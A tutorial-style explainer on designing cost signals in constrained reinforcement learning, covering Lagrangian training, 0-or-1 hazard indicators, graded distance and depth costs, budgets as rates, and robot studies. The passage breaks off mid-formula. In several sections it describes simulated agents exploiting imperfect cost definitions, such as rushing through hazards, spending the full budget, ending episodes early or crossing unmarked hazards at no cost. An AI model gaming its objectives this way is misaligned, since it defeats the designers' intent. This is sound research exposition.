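# Designing cost signals for harm: hazard indicators, shaped costs and rare or delayed events

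## What is a cost signal, and how does an agent learn from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the cost signal, which marks harm or danger. The agent must then collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost within a limit. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the cost, and in the basic method the agent learns what to avoid only from this signal. Engineers have written such rules mainly for simulated robots and driving agents, but the question of how to define the cost also arises with language models.

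For example, a robot has to cross a floor to reach a goal, and a disc-shaped hazard of radius 1 m, such as a patch of spilled oil, lies in the way. At each step the robot moves 0.25 m if it drives slowly and 0.5 m if it drives fast. It can drive straight over the centre, which takes it through 2 m of oil. It can clip the edge along a line that passes 0.8 m from the centre, which takes it through 2 × √(1² − 0.8²) = 1.2 m of oil, never more than 0.2 m in from the edge. Or it can go round. If the robot starts 2 m short of the centre and the goal lies 2 m beyond it, the straight route is 4 m long and the shortest route round is about 4.5 m. A robot that earns more reward for arriving sooner therefore always has a small incentive to drive through the oil.

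The state is the robot's situation at one moment, which here includes its position and speed and the locations of the oil and the goal. An action is what the robot does next, here a heading and a speed. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on the state. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

### Reward, cost and the limit

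A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a task. In it, the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, took the framework from a 1999 treatment by Eitan Altman, and later papers repeat their definition with little change. With a single cost, the problem is:

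maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its average total reward, C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the budget. A policy is feasible if its average total cost stays within the budget. The agent's task is to find the feasible policy with the highest average total reward. A policy that exceeds the budget is not a solution, even if it earns more reward.

In most of this work, costs cannot be negative. *CSPO* (2026), for example, defines them that way. Driving carefully later in the episode can therefore keep the robot's total cost from rising, but cannot reduce it.

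How much a given budget allows depends on how the costs are added up. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They summed the raw costs over episodes of 1,000 steps and set the budget d to 25. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to an unsafe step and 0 to any other, so this budget allows a robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps. Achiam and colleagues instead discounted costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ to the power t, with γ = 0.995. Because a cost 200 steps away then counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, a discounted budget is not a simple count of unsafe steps.

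The limit also applies to an average. Nine clean episodes and a tenth with 250 unsafe steps average exactly 25 per episode, so the policy that produced them is feasible. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that must keep a process below a maximum temperature, and warns that a CMDP offers only statistical guarantees and does not rule out individual violations. An agent that a paper reports as "satisfying the constraint" may therefore still exceed the limit in some episodes. Ray and colleagues note that the framework can also express stricter requirements, such as a limit on the probability of a large total or a separate limit for each state, but most experiments use the plain average.

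### Who decides what

People easily conflate harm, hazard, cost and budget, which causes a good deal of confusion about safe reinforcement learning.

Engineering standards already separate harm from hazard. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines *harm* (2013) as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and *hazard* (2013) as a potential source of harm. When the robot skids on the oil and hurts somebody's ankle, the injury is the harm and the oil is the hazard. The oil is still a hazard on the many occasions when the robot crosses it and nothing happens. It is largely up to the people at risk, lawmakers and standards bodies to decide what counts as harm, while the designer chooses which states or events to mark as hazards.

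The cost function is code that turns those marks into numbers. The simulator's developers write it for a benchmark, and whoever sets up the training writes it for an application. It may assign a cost to entering the oil, going deep into it, or driving towards it too fast, which are different ways of describing the same hazard.

The budget is also a separate decision. Ray and colleagues gave Safety Gym cost functions but deliberately set no threshold, which they considered the human designer's job. They left the form of the constraint, such as a limit on the average total cost, to the algorithm. A designer can therefore tighten the budget or rewrite the cost function without changing the other, and either will change which routes past the oil the robot may take.

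A violation is an occurrence of the unsafe condition itself, which an experimenter counts independently of the cost the agent trained on. If the cost is 1 in the oil and 0 elsewhere, it matches the violation count. With a more elaborate cost the two can differ, and a low training cost is then weak evidence of few violations.

### One round of Lagrangian training

The most common way to solve a CMDP in practice is to put a price on cost. Lagrangian methods fold the reward and the limit into one expression:

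R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase the value of the expression, and adjusts λ according to whether the policy keeps to the budget. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, adds this learned weight to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small, clipped steps.

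The agent starts each round by acting under its current policy while the program records every state, action, reward and cost. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes, per round. The program then adds up the costs within each episode and takes the mean of these totals. Suppose the mean is 40 and the budget is 25.

The program then trains a cost critic, a second neural network that estimates the total future cost from a given state or action. It fits this critic to the recorded costs, just as it fits a reward critic to the recorded rewards. The cost critic is needed because an episode's total cost does not show which actions caused it. If the robot turns towards the oil four steps before reaching it, no cost is recorded for the turn itself, but a trained cost critic assigns a higher expected cost to the states after the turn than to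 the states before it. An action's cost advantage is its expected cost minus the average for that state, so a positive value means that the action is more costly than usual.

The multiplier moves by a simple rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (mean episode cost − d))

The learning rate η scales each change in λ. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) starts λ at 1 and sets η to 0.035. With those values and a budget of 25, the plain rule responds to a mean cost of 40 by raising λ to 1 + 0.035 × (40 − 25) = 1.525. If the next batch averages 20, λ falls to 1.35. Implementations often pass the step through an optimiser that rescales it, but they still compare mean cost with the budget and stop λ from falling below zero. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does this and sets no upper limit on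 λ.

Last, the program updates the policy. It scores each recorded action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, and makes actions with a positive score more likely. Suppose a turn towards the oil has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5. At λ = 1 its score is 0.5, so the robot will do it more often. If only λ changes, rising to 1.525 in a later round, the score falls to about −0.29 and the robot will do it less.

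The order of the steps varies. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open software library, lists the multiplier first, then the policy, then the two critics, so each round uses estimates from the previous round's critics.

The cost signal enters this procedure in two places. Its total over an episode sets the penalty weight λ, while its timing and size at each step train the cost critic, whose estimates determine which actions are penalized. Two cost functions can give the same episode totals, and so the same λ, while one makes it much easier for the critic to learn which actions led to the danger.

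The penalty weight also lags behind the agent's behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual rule for updating the weight acts like integral control in engineering. Because the rule accumulates past error, the weight overshoots and oscillates, and the agent breaks its cost limit along the way. To correct this, they add terms for the current error and its trend.

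Solving directly for the best multiplier, instead of adjusting it gradually, does not help by itself. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero whenever the average cost is under the limit and the maximum allowed value whenever it is over, so the multiplier would jump between the two at the limit. They replace the jump with a smooth response that can begin before the average cost exceeds the limit.

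An experiment by Achiam and colleagues shows this lag. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running round a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it is more than 3 units to either side of the centre line. Under a Lagrangian rule, the robot kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th training round, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks with a point-shaped robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 did enforce the constraint, but it could reduce the reward substantially.

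### Why not just subtract a penalty from the reward?

A designer could pick a fixed weight, subtract the weighted cost from the reward, and run an ordinary algorithm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to a fixed fine, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

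Ray and colleagues argue that safety engineering works by keeping a system away from hazards, which is naturally a constraint. A designer who uses a penalty instead has to convert the desired level of safety into a trade-off weight, and can't check that weight before running the training. If the weight is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually saturate, meaning that past some point, reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A budget expresses this, but a fixed weight does not.

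In a 2017 comparison, Achiam and colleagues trained the Ant-Circle robot with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. The robot maximised its reward but ran up massive costs with a weight of 1, while a weight of 5 kept its cost down but it never learned to earn any reward. Their own algorithm, which computes a new weight at every update, found a workable balance between reward and cost with the cost limit set at 10.

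The result is striking but narrow. The researchers tested only three weights, and one between 1 and 5 might have worked well. They also applied each weight to a cost that included an added prediction of danger, so the values 1 and 5 have no meaning outside that set-up.

Spoor and colleagues have since run a much finer search, training agents at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten repetitions of each. They compared the best fixed weight for a given budget with two automatic rules. Good fixed weights often exist. In a circle task with a point-shaped robot and a budget of 10, the best one earned slightly more reward than either automatic rule, at a cost of about 4. But the right weight depended heavily on the task and the budget, and the only way to find it was to train at many weights first. Even a weight chosen this way could perform badly. For a four-legged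 robot with a speed limit and a budget of 25, the chosen weight gave an average return of about −2,600, and returns varied enormously between runs, while an automatic rule that met the budget earned about 3,300.

The case against fixed penalties holds, though less strongly than the 2017 result suggests. A fixed weight can work, but the designer has to find it through trial runs and repeat them when the task or the budget changes.

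In the same study, neither automatic rule was consistently better than the other. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed weight and both automatic rules all had average costs slightly or clearly above the limit. Individual runs varied so much that a method with a good average could still produce an agent that exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues wonder whether practitioners should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

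Ray and colleagues' second argument for constraints was that a fixed trade-off ignores the need to stay safe during training, when a real robot could already hurt someone. This argument is weaker than it looks, because writing safety as a constraint does not ensure that the agent meets it during training. With Lagrangian training, the agent often doesn't, as with the Ant-Circle robot that learned to run.

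Separating cost from reward does not remove the trade-off between them. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian removed almost all of ordinary PPO's cost above the limit, but earned only 24% of its return. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the other constrained method they tested, earned 78% of PPO's return but kept more than half of its excess cost. This reversed the 2017 finding that it kept within limits better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and ran only three repetitions per task, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the trade-off was clear.

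### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own approach. Much of the worry about advanced agents is that they will optimize a reward function that looks right but differs from what its designer wanted. A constrained agent still needs a reward function, and it needs a cost function too. If people write bad reward functions, they will also write bad cost functions, and the constraint will only have moved the problem from one function to another.

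The first part of their reply is that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because techniques that learn a reward from human judgements can learn a cost in the same way. That seems right, but it doesn't address the original objection, since a learned cost can be wrong too.

They also conjecture that a list of "don'ts" is easier to learn, and easier to transfer between tasks, than a single score that mixes prohibitions with goals. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another. This is plausible and a good practical reason to keep costs and rewards separate, but their paper doesn't test it and lists safe transfer between tasks as future work.

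The designer still has to get the cost function right. A Lagrange multiplier corrects a badly chosen weight because the program can measure the average cost and compare it with the budget, but the program has nothing to compare the cost function with. If the designer forgets to mark the oil as a hazard, the robot will drive through it in every episode, record a cost of zero, and satisfy any budget.

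## What does a 0-or-1 hazard signal forbid?

The simplest way to mark the oil as a hazard is to charge the robot 1 for every step it spends there and 0 for every other step. This is an indicator cost. The designer states an unsafe condition, and the cost function checks it at each step:

c = 1 if the condition holds, and c = 0 if it does not

With a 0-or-1 signal, the designer has to decide where an oil patch begins, but not how much worse the middle is than the edge. The total is easy to interpret because it is the number of unsafe steps. But it leaves out how deep into the oil the robot went and how fast it was moving, and both matter.

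### What Safety Gym charges for

In Safety Gym, where the default costs are indicators, Ray and colleagues gave the robot five kinds of thing to avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should stay out of. Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move, and pillars are fixed obstacles that it should not touch. In tasks where the robot has to press one particular button, it should not press any of the others. Gremlins are moving objects, so the robot has to keep out of their path as well as avoid driving into them.

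At each step the simulator outputs a separate cost for each kind, plus an aggregate. The aggregate can be the sum of the costs or a flag that is 1 if any of them is above zero. A robot that pushes a vase while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 2 under the sum and 1 under the flag. With the flag, a robot that is already in a hazard can push vases without adding to the aggregate cost.

Ray and colleagues used the flag in their own experiments and set a single limit of 25 on it. That limit covers unsafe steps of every kind, so a robot that never enters a hazard may use all 25 on vases. A designer who cares more about one kind than another can use the separate costs and give each its own limit.

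A 0-or-1 hazard signal forbids only what the designer includes in its condition. The documentation for the *Goal* navigation task in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists eight hazards and one vase at level 1, where only the hazards carry a cost, so a robot trained at that level isn't penalized for hitting the vase. Level 2 has ten of each, and both carry a cost.

### A budget on an indicator is a rate

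Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a budget is easier to set for an indicator than for other costs. Suppose an episode has T steps and the cost at step t has weight γ to the power t. The average total cost is then the weighted sum of the average costs at each step. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is simply the probability that it is 1, so:

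C(π) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(unsafe at step t)

Let Z be the sum of the weights γᵗ. Dividing by Z turns the weighted sum into a weighted average of probabilities, which is the chance that a step picked at random is unsafe, if earlier steps are more likely to be picked in proportion to their weights. Hence:

C(π) = Z × Pr(unsafe), and the limit C(π) ≤ d means Pr(unsafe) ≤ d / Z

Without discounting, every weight is 1 and Z is the number of steps, which gives the 2.5% for Safety Gym's usual budget of 25. The designer can choose a percentage first and calculate the budget from it. With an arbitrary cost function, the budget doesn't correspond to a percentage of steps, and Roy and colleagues cite researchers who first had to train an unconstrained agent to find out what range of costs was normal.

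A cost critic usually estimates a discounted total, so the limit has to be on the same scale before a program compares the two. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use this conversion:

limit for the critic = d × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ))

This limit is the permitted rate, d / T, multiplied by Z. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, Z is almost exactly 100, so a budget of 25 becomes a limit of 2.5. A programmer who forgot the conversion and compared the critic's estimate with 25 would allow the robot to be unsafe on a quarter of its steps. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps permits a rate of 2.5%, and Li and colleagues' navigation tasks permit the same rate, with a budget of 10 over 400 steps.

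The conversion treats unsafe steps as if they were spread evenly over the episode. At γ = 0.99, 25 consecutive unsafe steps have a discounted cost, measured from the first step of the episode, of about 22 if they begin immediately and about 0.15 if they begin at step 500. When checking the limit, Roy and colleagues avoid this distortion by averaging the raw cost over all recorded steps with equal weight. They still train the critic with a discount because that makes learning more stable.

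### Setting a rate instead of a penalty

Roy and colleagues did their study at the games company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to follow several rules at once. In their test task, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With only the marker rule, all seven agents obeyed it and many also did well at the task. With the terrain rule added, only 2 of the 49 agents obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents did.

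The study covers a single task, and its grid of seven values per weight is coarse, so a good combination may lie between the points. Spoor and colleagues' finer search did find good fixed weights, but on tasks with a single cost. Together, the results suggest that good weights exist but quickly become hard to find as rules are added. With indicator costs, the designer can specify 90%, 99% and 99%, and the weights are found during training.

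Roy and colleagues warn that if the agent takes a long time to discover how to obey a rule, the multiplier for that rule can grow very large and destabilise learning. They therefore rescale the multipliers so that these and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. Several unmet rules can then leave the main task with almost no weight, so they also add a constraint on task success.

Because the marker rule requires the agent to do something, Roy and colleagues invert the condition and set the cost to 1 − I, where I is 1 when the agent is looking at the marker. The cost is then 1 for every step spent looking elsewhere, and it is never negative. Flipping the sign of I instead would give the agent a bonus for looking. An agent that gets a bonus at every step has a reason to prolong the episode, while one that gets a penalty at every step has a reason to end it.

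Inverting the condition keeps a prohibition from accidentally becoming a bonus. If the limit is on the total cost, the agent still has an incentive to end the episode early, because a shorter episode has fewer steps on which to incur a cost. Roy and colleagues address this more directly by limiting the average cost per step.

### The fast way through the oil

The robot's straight route crosses 2 m of oil. At 0.25 m per step, it spends 8 steps in the oil and incurs a cost of 8. At 0.5 m per step, it spends 4 steps there and incurs a cost of 4. If the danger is skidding, the faster crossing is surely more dangerous, yet it incurs half the cost. Driving fast also earns the robot more reward, so the reward and the cost signal both push it toward the more dangerous crossing.

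Total cost ranks rushing through the centre of the oil as safer than slowly clipping its edge. Clipping the edge means crossing 1.2 m of oil, which takes about 4.8 steps and so costs about 4.8, while rushing through the centre costs 4.

A positive budget then permits some of this behaviour. With a budget of 4 per episode, the robot may cross the centre at full speed every time, but may cross slowly only every other time. With a budget of 1, it may cross at full speed in one episode out of four if it goes round in the other three. Crossing earns more reward than going round, so even the best feasible policy will use the budget. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random, for example by crossing one time in four.

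An agent will use its budget wherever being unsafe brings the most reward, which is easy to miss if you read the budget as a safety margin. Only a budget of zero forbids the oil altogether, and agents in experiments seldom reach exactly zero.

A 0-or-1 hazard signal does not measure severity. In Li and colleagues' version of the speed-limit tasks, a one-legged hopping robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which its speed is above 0.7402. The cost is the same whether the robot is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit, so once it is over, the cost does not discourage it from going as fast as it can. A designer who wants depth inside a hazard or excess speed to count needs a graded cost.

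### Charging per step, per entry or per episode

The bargain on fast crossings comes from charging for each step, which is a choice. The designer could instead charge 1 each time the robot enters the oil, or 1 for any episode in which it enters at all. The signal is still only ever 0 or 1, but the totals come out very differently:

| What the robot does | Charge per step | Charge per entry | Charge per episode |
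|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the centre slowly | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses the centre fast | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clips the edge slowly | about 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dips in for one step, three times | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stops in the oil for 100 steps | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Counting every step inside a hazard suits harm that builds up with time, such as exposure to heat, because it gives the robot a reason to leave. Counting each entry once suits harm that happens at the boundary. Crossing the hazard faster then no longer lowers the total, but a robot that is already inside has no reason to leave. Counting at most one violation per episode makes this drawback worse, because nothing the robot does after the first violation adds to the total.

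The last two also require memory. To assign a cost for each entry, the program has to compare the robot's current position with its previous one. To assign a cost only once per episode, it has to know whether it has already done so. Unless the state includes that fact, the cost critic can't distinguish an episode where the cost is still to come from one where it has already been assigned.

Ending the episode at the first violation makes all three charges equal. Li and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, ending the episode when the car collided with something, left the road or drove on the wrong side. When they let episodes continue, a car that left the road could stay off it until time ran out. Early in training, these long, useless stretches filled the stored data and badly hindered learning.

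The charge per episode comes closest to what people usually mean by a 1% risk of an accident, because its average is the probability that an episode contains a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) relate this to the ordinary charge per step in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Keeping that average below δ is therefore enough to keep the risk per episode below δ. The corresponding limit per step is δ divided by the number of steps in an episode. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, that means fewer than one unsafe step in 100,000 on average.

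The usual budget of 25 is 2,500 times larger than 0.01. It doesn't guarantee any limit on the risk per episode, because a robot that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode still meets it.

The two limits are not equivalent, though, and counting cost at every step can make the limit needlessly strict. A robot that crosses the oil slowly in one episode out of 100 has a 1% risk of a violation and an average cost of 0.08. To lower its average cost to 0.01, it could cross in only one episode out of 800. This gap widens as violations last longer.

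Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained their robots with a cost at each step. Learning tended to stall when the cost was assigned once per episode, and they suggest this may be because the signal was so sparse. The agent receives only one number per episode, which is the same for a brief slip and a complete failure.

### How long does a violation last?

Ray and colleagues recommended judging the safety of a whole training run by its cost rate, partly because equal total costs typically mean equal risk. The cost rate is the total cost divided by the number of steps. They acknowledged that it can hide instability, since a run that swings between safe and unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one.

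Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the total cost also doesn't show how long each violation lasts. They compare two paths with similar total costs around a forbidden circle. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that the longer stay is more harmful, and that it is less informative because an agent learns more about where the boundary is by crossing it briefly.

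Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, the program divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It takes the highest value from each batch of episodes and averages these over a period of training. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and use only the highest tenth of the batch values, so that it reflects the worst behaviour. Twenty-five unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode score 0.025 if they are consecutive and 0.001 if no two are adjacent, though the total is 25 either way.

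They tested EMCC on Circle2D, a small task in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest version, *Constrained Policy Optimization* had the same cost rate, 0.11, as WCSAC, which limits the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. But WCSAC made far longer visits to the forbidden area. Its EMCC was 0.57 in the middle third of training and 0.50 in the last third, compared with 0.31 and 0.20 for *Constrained Policy Optimization*. If anything, these values understate the difference, because each value for *Constrained Policy Optimization* was the worst of a batch of ten episodes, while WCSAC's batches contained only one. There were only three repetitions.

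EMCC also corrects for early endings. In a hopping task where episodes could end early, a Lagrangian algorithm called TRPO-Lag at first had a lower average cost per episode than a rival, SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Relative to episode length, its longest violations were worse, with an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76. As with the marker rule, a total can make an agent look safe because its episodes end before it can do much wrong.

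A low EMCC does not prove that an agent is safe either. On three of the four Circle2D versions, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden circle. It spent about 9 steps of a 50-step episode there, well over the budget of 5. Like the per-step cost, EMCC favours rushing through a hazard, and it does not measure how far into the hazard the agent goes. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the average cost, which would have shown that TRPO-Lag was over budget.

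### Indicator costs on walking robots

Engineers use indicator costs on real machines, where many limits are naturally yes-or-no. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot in simulation, and also tested their method in the real world. Their method assigns a cost when the robot's joint angles, joint speeds or motor torques leave their permitted ranges, when any part other than a foot touches the ground, when its body is too low or tilts too far, or when its feet land out of step with the chosen gait.

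They call a limit on such a cost a probabilistic constraint and set it as a probability between 0 and 1. A limit of zero would mean "never", but they found that hard to satisfy when both the policy and the surroundings involve chance. They therefore chose small positive limits for everything except the gait, which needs to match only approximately. For training, they divide the probability by 1 − γ to convert it to a discounted limit for an endless episode.

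The joint costs are averages of several indicators. On a robot with twelve joints, each joint outside its range adds 1/12 per step, so one joint out of range for twelve steps adds the same total as all twelve out of range for one step. If one overworked motor can break the robot, averaging hides the problem, and a separate limit for each joint would be safer.

The practical gain was less tuning. An engineer can read joint and motor limits directly from the file that describes the robot, and the same list of prohibitions carries over from one robot to the next. Kim and colleagues needed three reward terms, where they say earlier work often used ten or more, and adjusted only one coefficient between robots. Indicators explain only part of this gain, because the method also limits the averages of some physical quantities, such as how fast a foot slides while it is on the ground. Some sliding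 is unavoidable on a slippery surface, so an indicator that gave a 1 for any sliding would make the limit impossible to meet.

Mestres and colleagues have since trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and ran the controllers on the real robot without further training. When squatting, for example, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. Their cost for each time step was close to an indicator, with a small graded term to discourage the robot from getting near the limit. In simulation, their method produced far fewer episodes with a violation than ordinary PPO. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method on the squatting task, but only when the penalty had the right weight.

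*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which studies a small two-legged robot called Bolt, uses a related formula. Each constraint produces a number that is positive when the robot breaks the constraint. The formula limits the probability that this number is above zero, not how far above zero it goes.

How often robots break such limits varies widely. In *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a walking robot with an arm broke no hard constraints and broke each soft one at most 0.08% of the time. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the robot also broke no hard constraints in 5,000 episodes, but it exceeded a soft speed limit 11.58% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to commands that conflicted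 with the limit, and otherwise treats it as the expected result of constraining a probability. Training without the speed constraint almost doubled the figure, so the constraint had an effect. But a percentage of time doesn't show how far the robot exceeded the limit.

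## How is distance or risk turned into a graded cost?

A shaped cost varies with how deep, how near or how likely the danger is. The designer chooses a quantity the program can measure at every step, such as distance or speed, and a formula that converts it into a cost. These choices determine what information the program needs, which behaviour the agent learns to avoid, and what a budget means.

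### Depth inside the hazard

To make the middle of the oil cost more than its edge, the designer can charge for depth:

c = max(0, R − d)

R is the hazard's radius and d is the robot's distance from its centre. The cost is zero outside the hazard, rises steadily from the edge inwards, and reaches R at the centre. Calculating the cost requires the hazard's position and size at every step. A simulator has both, but a real robot may not.

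A robot that crosses the centre at 0.25 m per step is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 m deep at successive steps, for a total depth cost of 4.0. If it clips the edge instead, its depths are about 0.06, 0.16, 0.2, 0.16 and 0.06 m, for a total of about 0.64. An indicator gives these routes costs of 8 and 5, so the depth cost separates them far more clearly. The indicator also gives rushing through the centre a lower cost than slowly clipping the edge. The depth cost reverses that ranking, because rushing through the centre now has a cost of 2.0. But doubling the speed still halves the cost of a crossing.

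*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) gives this formula for the hazards in its Safety Gym tasks. However, the benchmark's default settings turn every positive cost into a 1, according to the notes for ALF, a software library that loads these tasks.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses two variants. One divides the depth by the radius, giving max(0, 1 − d/R), so the centre of a small hazard has the same cost as the centre of a large one. The other squares that fraction, in a task where a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards. Squaring gives shallow contact a very low cost. The edge-clip would have a cost of about 0.1 and the slow crossing 2.75, a ratio of about 28 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

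### Excess over a limit

The same idea works for any quantity with a limit:

c = w × max(0, x − limit)

Engineers call this a hinge, because its graph is flat up to the limit and then bends upwards. The weight w sets how much each unit of excess adds to the cost. The program needs only the limit and a reading of x, which might be a speed, a height or a motor's power.

A hinge penalizes large excesses more than small ones. In CRAX, a one-legged hopping robot has a speed limit of 0.74 m/s. With an indicator, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps lets it exceed the limit on 25 steps, at any speed. With a hinge and a weight of 1, the same budget lets it exceed the limit by 0.025 m/s on every step, or by 1 m/s on 25 steps. Which is better depends on the reason for the limit. A tiny constant excess may be harmless if the limit keeps a motor from gradually overheating, but it isn't if a part breaks at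 0.74 m/s.

### Charging before the robot gets there

Depth and hinge costs are zero until the robot has already broken the limit. Designers who want an earlier warning can enlarge the hazard by a margin m:

c = 1 if d < R + m, and c = 0 otherwise

This cost is still an indicator. It now discourages coming close to the hazard as well as entering it, but it assigns the same value to both. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that share a space, giving each pair a cost of 1 at every step on which they are less than 0.2 apart.

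He and colleagues tested margins of several sizes and argue that finding a good one takes a lot of manual effort. They also think it is unrealistic to assume that a designer knows the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step. They instead search for a cost automatically. They use a tiny neural network with 41 parameters, whose only input is the range sensors that detect hazards, and add its output to the ordinary cost. The search starts with 50 random networks, trains agents with each, keeps the tenth that led to the fewest violations, and randomly changes those for the next round. The network they finally chose assigns a cost to positions right beside the hazard, much like a margin.

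He and colleagues also tried a charge for each step of approach:

c = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

The program needs the distance to the nearest hazard now and one step ago, but not the hazard's size. The costs add up to the total distance the robot has moved towards the hazard. If it moves from 3 m to 0.5 m from the edge of the oil and then goes around without getting closer, its total cost is 2.5, even though it never enters the oil. Moving away doesn't reduce the total, so a robot that repeatedly moves half a metre closer and back adds 0.5 each time. Without the max, the cost would be the signed change in distance, and moving away would reduce the total.

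He and colleagues call the approach cost very conservative because it penalizes any step towards a hazard, however distant. Their 0-or-1 version is even stricter because, as they write the formula, a step that leaves the distance unchanged also has a cost of 1. A robot that circles the oil at a safe distance, or stands still, therefore incurs that cost at every step.

A smooth risk field avoids a sudden edge by letting the cost fade with distance. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, designed one for a small four-rotor drone that flies between cylindrical obstacles. With their settings, the cost is approximately:

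- outside, at s metres from the edge: c = exp(−4s)
- inside, at a depth of p metres: c = 1 + tanh(p)

The cost is about 0.14 at half a metre from the obstacle, 0.37 at a quarter of a metre, close to 1 at the edge and 1.46 half a metre inside. It never reaches 2, because the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The full formula smooths the join at the edge.

Tan and colleagues chose this shape because they train the drone by calculating how small changes in its controls would change the cost. A plain indicator is useless for that because it is flat everywhere except at the edge. The ceiling of 2 keeps one deep collision from dominating an update. But the program needs the position and radius of every obstacle, which they give the drone in both training and flight.

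Driving agents often use time to collision instead of distance. For example, *BAP-SRL* (2026) adds a graded time-to-collision risk to a 0-or-1 cost for an impact.

### Predicting danger

All these formulas rely on distance, or something like it, being a good guide to danger. But a robot half a metre from the oil may be driving towards it or away from it, and of the costs above, only the approach charge and those based on time to collision differ between these cases. A learned prediction can also take the robot's motion into account.

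Achiam and colleagues added such a prediction to a 0-or-1 cost:

c⁺ = c + p

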